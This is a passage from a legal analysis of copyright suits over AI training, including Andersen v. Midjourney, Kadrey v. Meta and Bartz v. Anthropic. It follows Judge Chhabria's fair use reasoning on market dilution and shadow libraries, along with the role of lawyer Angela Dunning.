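Confusion may be the artists' biggest problem, though. Whoever typed Brom's name into Midjourney knows that he didn't paint the knight. A buyer could be misled only if the user later sells the picture without saying where it came from. Someone might also believe that Brom agreed to let Midjourney use his name, but the false endorsement claim already covers that, and the artists could win that claim without anyone owning a style. Dunning's warning is a good argument against the trade dress claim but has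 little bearing on the false endorsement claim.

### The evidence and the delays

Discovery has largely settled whether Midjourney used the LAION images. In a joint letter to the court dated 17 December 2025, which Dunning signed for Midjourney, the artists quoted the company's answer that it had "filtered data from the LAION-400M and LAION-5B datasets" to select desirable images for training. The two sides now disagree about the filters. The artists say Midjourney used them to pick out high-quality copyrighted work, and that it identified watermarked pictures and trained on them anyway. Midjourney called that account "exactly wrong" and argued that the artists had never properly asked about filters. The passages describing what the watermark filter did are blacked out in the public copy of the letter.

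Midjourney has also kept the case narrower than the artists wanted. In June 2025 Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros refused to make it hand over training data from sources other than LAION, because the copyright claims did not concern that data. The artists responded in January 2026 by asking to amend their complaint again, citing evidence of further copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). By then eight artists remained, not including McKernan, and they wanted to represent a class they estimated in the millions. The companies planned to oppose this, arguing that the artists' claims raise too many individual questions.

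Film studios have also sued Midjourney. In August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were opposing its attempt to narrow their case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

The trial in *Andersen* has been postponed repeatedly. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, gave the date as 8 September 2026. The court later moved the trial to 5 April 2027, with a hearing on summary judgment and class certification on 4 November 2026, but neither of those dates held. The artists asked for more time in January 2026, partly because they were struggling to find a machine learning expert willing to testify, while the companies blamed the artists for the slow pace. Orrick moved the hearing to 17 February 2027. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) noted that *Andersen*, though filed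 first, was now last in line for a fair use ruling among the seven suits it was tracking.

On 28 September 2026 Orrick granted the artists another extension over Stability AI's objection, but said he did not expect to allow any more delays. The class certification and summary judgment hearing is now set for 29 September 2027 and there is no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Midjourney's fair use defence has to wait until that hearing. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.

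## Fair use: from a Playboy photograph to Meta's language models

Midjourney is still waiting for a ruling on fair use, but Dunning has been on the winning side of two other fair use rulings. The first, in 2008, was about one small photograph in Playboy, and the second, in 2025, was about the books Meta used to train its Llama language models.

### A school portrait in Playboy

In 1996 the Mother Lode Photography studio took portraits of Colleen Shannon, a high school senior, who ordered a set of prints. Playboy featured her as a Playmate in its fiftieth anniversary issue, dated January 2004. The magazine printed one of the school portraits, shrunk and slightly cropped, on the page with her handwritten biography, without the studio's permission. Carla Calkins, who owned the studio with her husband, sued Playboy and Shannon in November 2006.

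Playboy did not dispute the copying and relied on fair use. In *Calkins v. Playboy Enterprises International, Inc*, Judge John Mendez (2008) granted the company summary judgment. On the first factor, he found that Playboy had used the portrait commercially, but only incidentally, since it was one of hundreds of pictures in the issue and did not appear on the cover. He also found the use transformative, although Playboy had barely altered the portrait, because the studio had made it as a gift for family and friends and Playboy used it to tell readers about Shannon's life.

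The second factor slightly favoured Calkins, because the portrait was creative and Playboy had taken away her right to decide whether to publish it. The third favoured neither side, because Playboy had copied the whole picture but could hardly have shown what Shannon looked like at school with less. The fourth, market harm, strongly favoured Playboy. The studio did not sell its clients' portraits to third parties, and nobody had ordered a reprint of this one since 1996. Calkins said she had lost sales but had no evidence linking any loss to the magazine.

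Cleary Gottlieb counts the case among Dunning's victories. The legal website Leagle's copy of the decision, *Calkins v. Playboy Enterprises Intern., Inc*, lists her first among the lawyers, just above Calkins's lawyer and the words "for Plaintiff". But she almost certainly acted for Playboy, because another lawyer from Cooley, her firm at the time, is listed for the defendants, and one firm would not have represented both sides. Mendez decided the motion in Playboy's favor without a hearing.

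### The authors' case against Meta

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors initially accused Meta of direct copying, vicarious infringement, removing copyright information, unfair competition, unjust enrichment and negligence. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026) reports that in November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed every claim except the one that Meta had copied the books to train Llama, which Meta had not asked him to dismiss. The later ruling on fair use concerned that claim. By 2025 there were thirteen plaintiffs, including Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz.

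The evidence showed that Meta had first tried to pay for books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But the rights to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and only one publisher quoted a price. Meta had meanwhile downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" that gives away books whether or not they are in copyright. In spring 2023, after the question had reached Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on those copies. It later downloaded a larger collection, Anna's Archive. In all, it downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

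Meta proposed that Chhabria rule on the thirteen authors' own claims before considering a class action. This spared the company an expensive fight over the class, but it meant that a victory for Meta would bind only those thirteen. Dunning and Ghajar led the briefing, and Shanmugam argued the motion in a three-hour hearing on 1 May 2025.

### How Chhabria applied the factors

Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025 in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He had no doubt that training was "highly transformative". People read novels and memoirs for entertainment or education, while Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit an email or translate a passage. Several of the authors suing Meta had testified that they used language models themselves, including for recipes and tax advice. They objected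 that Llama could imitate their styles, but copyright does not cover style.

Meta lost the argument over the second factor. It argued that it had used the books only for their "functional elements", such as statistics about word order and grammar. Chhabria answered that writers express their ideas through word order, word choice and grammar, so Meta had used the expression itself. That helped the authors only a little, because this factor seldom decides a case. The third factor favoured Meta, although it had copied entire books, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

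To show market harm, the authors relied mostly on lost licensing fees. Chhabria rejected the argument as circular. Anyone who sues over unlicensed copying has lost the fee for that copying, so if the loss counted, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner every time. Courts therefore disregard lost fees when the use is transformative. The authors also argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books.

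The authors called the downloads from shadow libraries piracy and said piracy could never be fair use. Chhabria thought this assumed the answer, because a fair use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He judged the downloads by Meta's purpose, which was training. But he did not accept Meta's view that the source of the books was irrelevant. If the downloads had helped the libraries, for example by earning them advertising revenue, that could have counted against Meta, but the authors had no evidence of this.

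### Market dilution and the missing evidence

Chhabria saw a "potentially winning argument" in market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it doesn't copy their work. Llama cannot reproduce a little-known romance novelist's book, for example, but people might use it to turn out thousands of other romances in the time she takes to write one. Readers may buy those instead, or never come across hers. He expected less harm to famous novelists, whose readers look for them by name, and more to the markets for news articles and gardening guides.

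Meta argued that harm counts only when the output infringes copyright. It relied on two cases in which video game companies had copied a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible products. The Ninth Circuit had treated the resulting competition as legitimate. Chhabria distinguished those cases because the game companies had wanted only the functional parts of the code, while training on other people's expression makes a language model write better. He acknowledged that dilution had rarely mattered before, but said no earlier technology could produce millions of competing works.

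The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their own motion. They had only a short discussion in an expert's report, which cited articles about AI-written books appearing on Amazon. Chhabria listed what was missing:

- whether Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books;
- whether those books competed with the ones these authors had written;
- how many sales the competition cost them, or would cost them later;
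- how much worse the threat was than if developers could not copy their books.

Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and its expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly afterwards. The authors offered only speculation in response, so they lost on market harm, much as Calkins had in 2008. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) noted that Chhabria had repeatedly asked at the hearing about AI content flooding the market. The hearing took place more than four months after the main period for gathering evidence had ended.

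Chhabria admitted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". He wrote that the ruling established only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had not built a record for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful in general. He thought training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

In a separate order two days later, Chhabria (2025) also ruled for Meta on a newer claim, that it had removed copyright information from the books to conceal infringement. He reasoned that a company that correctly believes its copying is fair use cannot intend to conceal infringement.

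### Dunning's account of the ruling

Dunning emphasised different parts of the decision when Todd interviewed her that week. She said the most important was the finding that training is highly transformative, which she summarised accurately. She also said that authors must now prove causation, with evidence that the model produces substitutes for their work and "would not be able to do this absent that training".

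Chhabria did raise causation, but his test was easier to meet. He asked whether copyrighted books had made Llama "meaningfully better" at writing competing books, not whether Llama could write them at all without those books. He also compared Llama with a model trained on no copyrighted books, not one that lacked only a single author's novels. Removing one book from a huge training set would probably change almost nothing, so a test based on a single author's work would defeat nearly every author's claim. He wrote that copyright owners generally need not prove market harm, since fair use is a defence, but these authors needed evidence because Meta had offered some of its own.

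Dunning added that causation is too individual a question for a class action. The ruling supports this argument better, because Chhabria expected dilution to vary with the genre and the author's fame. In a later brief that lists Dunning among its lawyers, Meta (2026) noted that Chhabria had expressed doubts about certifying a class. But the question of whether copyrighted books as a whole improved Llama has the same answer for every author, and a court could consider a narrower class, such as romance novelists.

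### Alsup's answer on dilution

Two days before Chhabria ruled, his colleague William Alsup had found training on books transformative and rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the developer of the Claude language models. Alsup compared competition from AI-written books to the effect of teaching schoolchildren to write well, which might also lead to "an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt", saying that teaching children to write is nothing like giving one person a way to generate countless books with very little effort.

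In *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, the law firm Fenwick considered Alsup's result consistent with Ninth Circuit precedent, including one of the video game cases that Meta had cited. The wording of the statute supports Chhabria, because it requires courts to consider how the use affects the market for the original and does not limit this to the effect of infringing output.

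Alsup was harder on pirated copies. He denied Anthropic summary judgment over books it had downloaded from pirate sites and allegedly kept in a permanent library, and he certified a class of copyright owners. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Developers would prefer Alsup's view of dilution and Chhabria's view of shadow libraries, but neither ruling binds other judges.

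### Free expression and the price of a licence

Dunning told Todd that no decision in her career had seemed so "monumentally important" for the future of an industry. She called fair use critical to First Amendment rights and to people's ability to expand human knowledge, and said Llama was "a huge step forward in realizing those goals". Her argument has a legal basis, since courts use fair use to stop copyright from stifling the creativity it is supposed to encourage. Chhabria accepted that training on books would probably help people create new expression, but he thought this public benefit favoured Meta only slightly.

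Chhabria's opinion also contains a strong reply to Dunning. A developer that loses on fair use can usually keep training if it pays for licences, and he thought companies expecting billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay. He called the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology "ridiculous". If authors cannot make money from their books, fewer people will write them, leaving less new work for anyone to build on.

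Meta's failed negotiations show that licensing is harder than this suggests. Still, publishers could acquire the missing rights from their authors, and a company that had considered spending $100 million had the money to wait for them, though universities and small developers might not. Chhabria suggested that training for non-profit purposes, such as medical research, might be fair use despite some dilution. Dunning's argument is therefore stronger when applied to researchers than to Meta.

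### The questions she left open in 2026

Dunning returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, an article she wrote with Arminda Bepko, another Cleary lawyer, and which a legal journal reprinted in April. They wrote that the critical question was whether AI models promote new expression or replace the works they trained on "by making accessible their protected expression". That wording favours developers because it leaves out dilution, where the output gives nobody access to the original. Elsewhere they did report Chhabria's dilution theory, and noted that the Copyright Office had endorsed a similar one in May 2025 guidance that does not bind courts.

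Their summary of the Meta ruling is more favourable to Meta than the ruling itself. Chhabria declined to decide whether a market for training licences existed, and he found it "hard to believe" that none would develop, but they wrote that he had noted that the market was "theoretical". The reprint identifies both writers as Cleary lawyers but does not mention that Dunning represents Meta and Midjourney, two of the companies whose cases it discusses.

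The article also covers *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), in which a judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defense of an AI developer that had copied summaries from a legal database to train a competing research tool. The tool was not generative AI, and the judge allowed an early appeal because he found the issues hard. Another open question was how much human work an AI-assisted picture needs to qualify for copyright. An artist who had written more than 600 prompts was suing the Copyright Office for refusing to register his picture.

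Dunning and Bepko predicted that 2026 would be "a defining year". They expected a New York court to reach summary judgment in the OpenAI copyright suits in August. They also expected motions before the end of the year that could decide the cases against Google, Nvidia and the makers of image generators. The schedule in the artists' suit against Midjourney has since slipped, and the next summary judgment hearing in the Meta case is not until 2027.

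### File-sharing and the postponed appeal

That hearing will deal with the claim Chhabria left undecided in June 2025, that Meta distributed copies of the books while downloading them. Meta used BitTorrent, which collects small pieces of a file from many other users' computers and, by default, sends pieces to other users while the download is still running. A Meta engineer wrote a script that stopped uploads after each download was complete, but apparently did not stop them during the download. Meta replied that uploading some of the data would not prove it had uploaded these authors' books.

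In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors amend their complaint to also accuse Meta of contributing to other people's infringement. In a June 2026 *Joint Case Management Statement*, they described a message from a former Meta employee who had refused to torrent Anna's Archive in early 2024 and complained that re-uploading copyrighted material was "not very legal". Meta disputes the authors' account of the documents. The filing lists Dunning among Meta's lawyers.

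The two sides have swapped positions on an early appeal. In July 2025 Meta wanted the fair use ruling to go to the Ninth Circuit while the file-sharing claim waited, and the authors wanted more evidence first, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey, Meta disagree on how to proceed* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the authors asked to appeal immediately, but only over the downloads from shadow libraries, leaving dilution for later. Their main reason was that judges had reached conflicting decisions on the question, according to MLex's *Authors seek to appeal US ruling* (2026).

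Meta called the conflict "illusory". The plaintiffs had quoted Alsup's remark that piracy of this kind is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", but Alsup added that he need not decide the case on that rule. According to Meta, he ruled against Anthropic because it had built a general library of books for many uses, whereas Meta had used its downloads only to research, develop and train its models. Meta is right about what decided *Bartz*, but "illusory" is an overstatement, because Chhabria's ruling cited Alsup's as contrary authority on whether a court should judge downloads by their eventual purpose.

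On 8 July 2026 Chhabria told the authors to wait until the issue could go to the Ninth Circuit with other cases in a "tidy package", as Law360 reported. Other copyright owners have sued Meta since his 2025 ruling, which did not bind them. The authors' next brief in *Kadrey* is due on 11 December 2026. In October Chhabria left the hearing set for 25 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).
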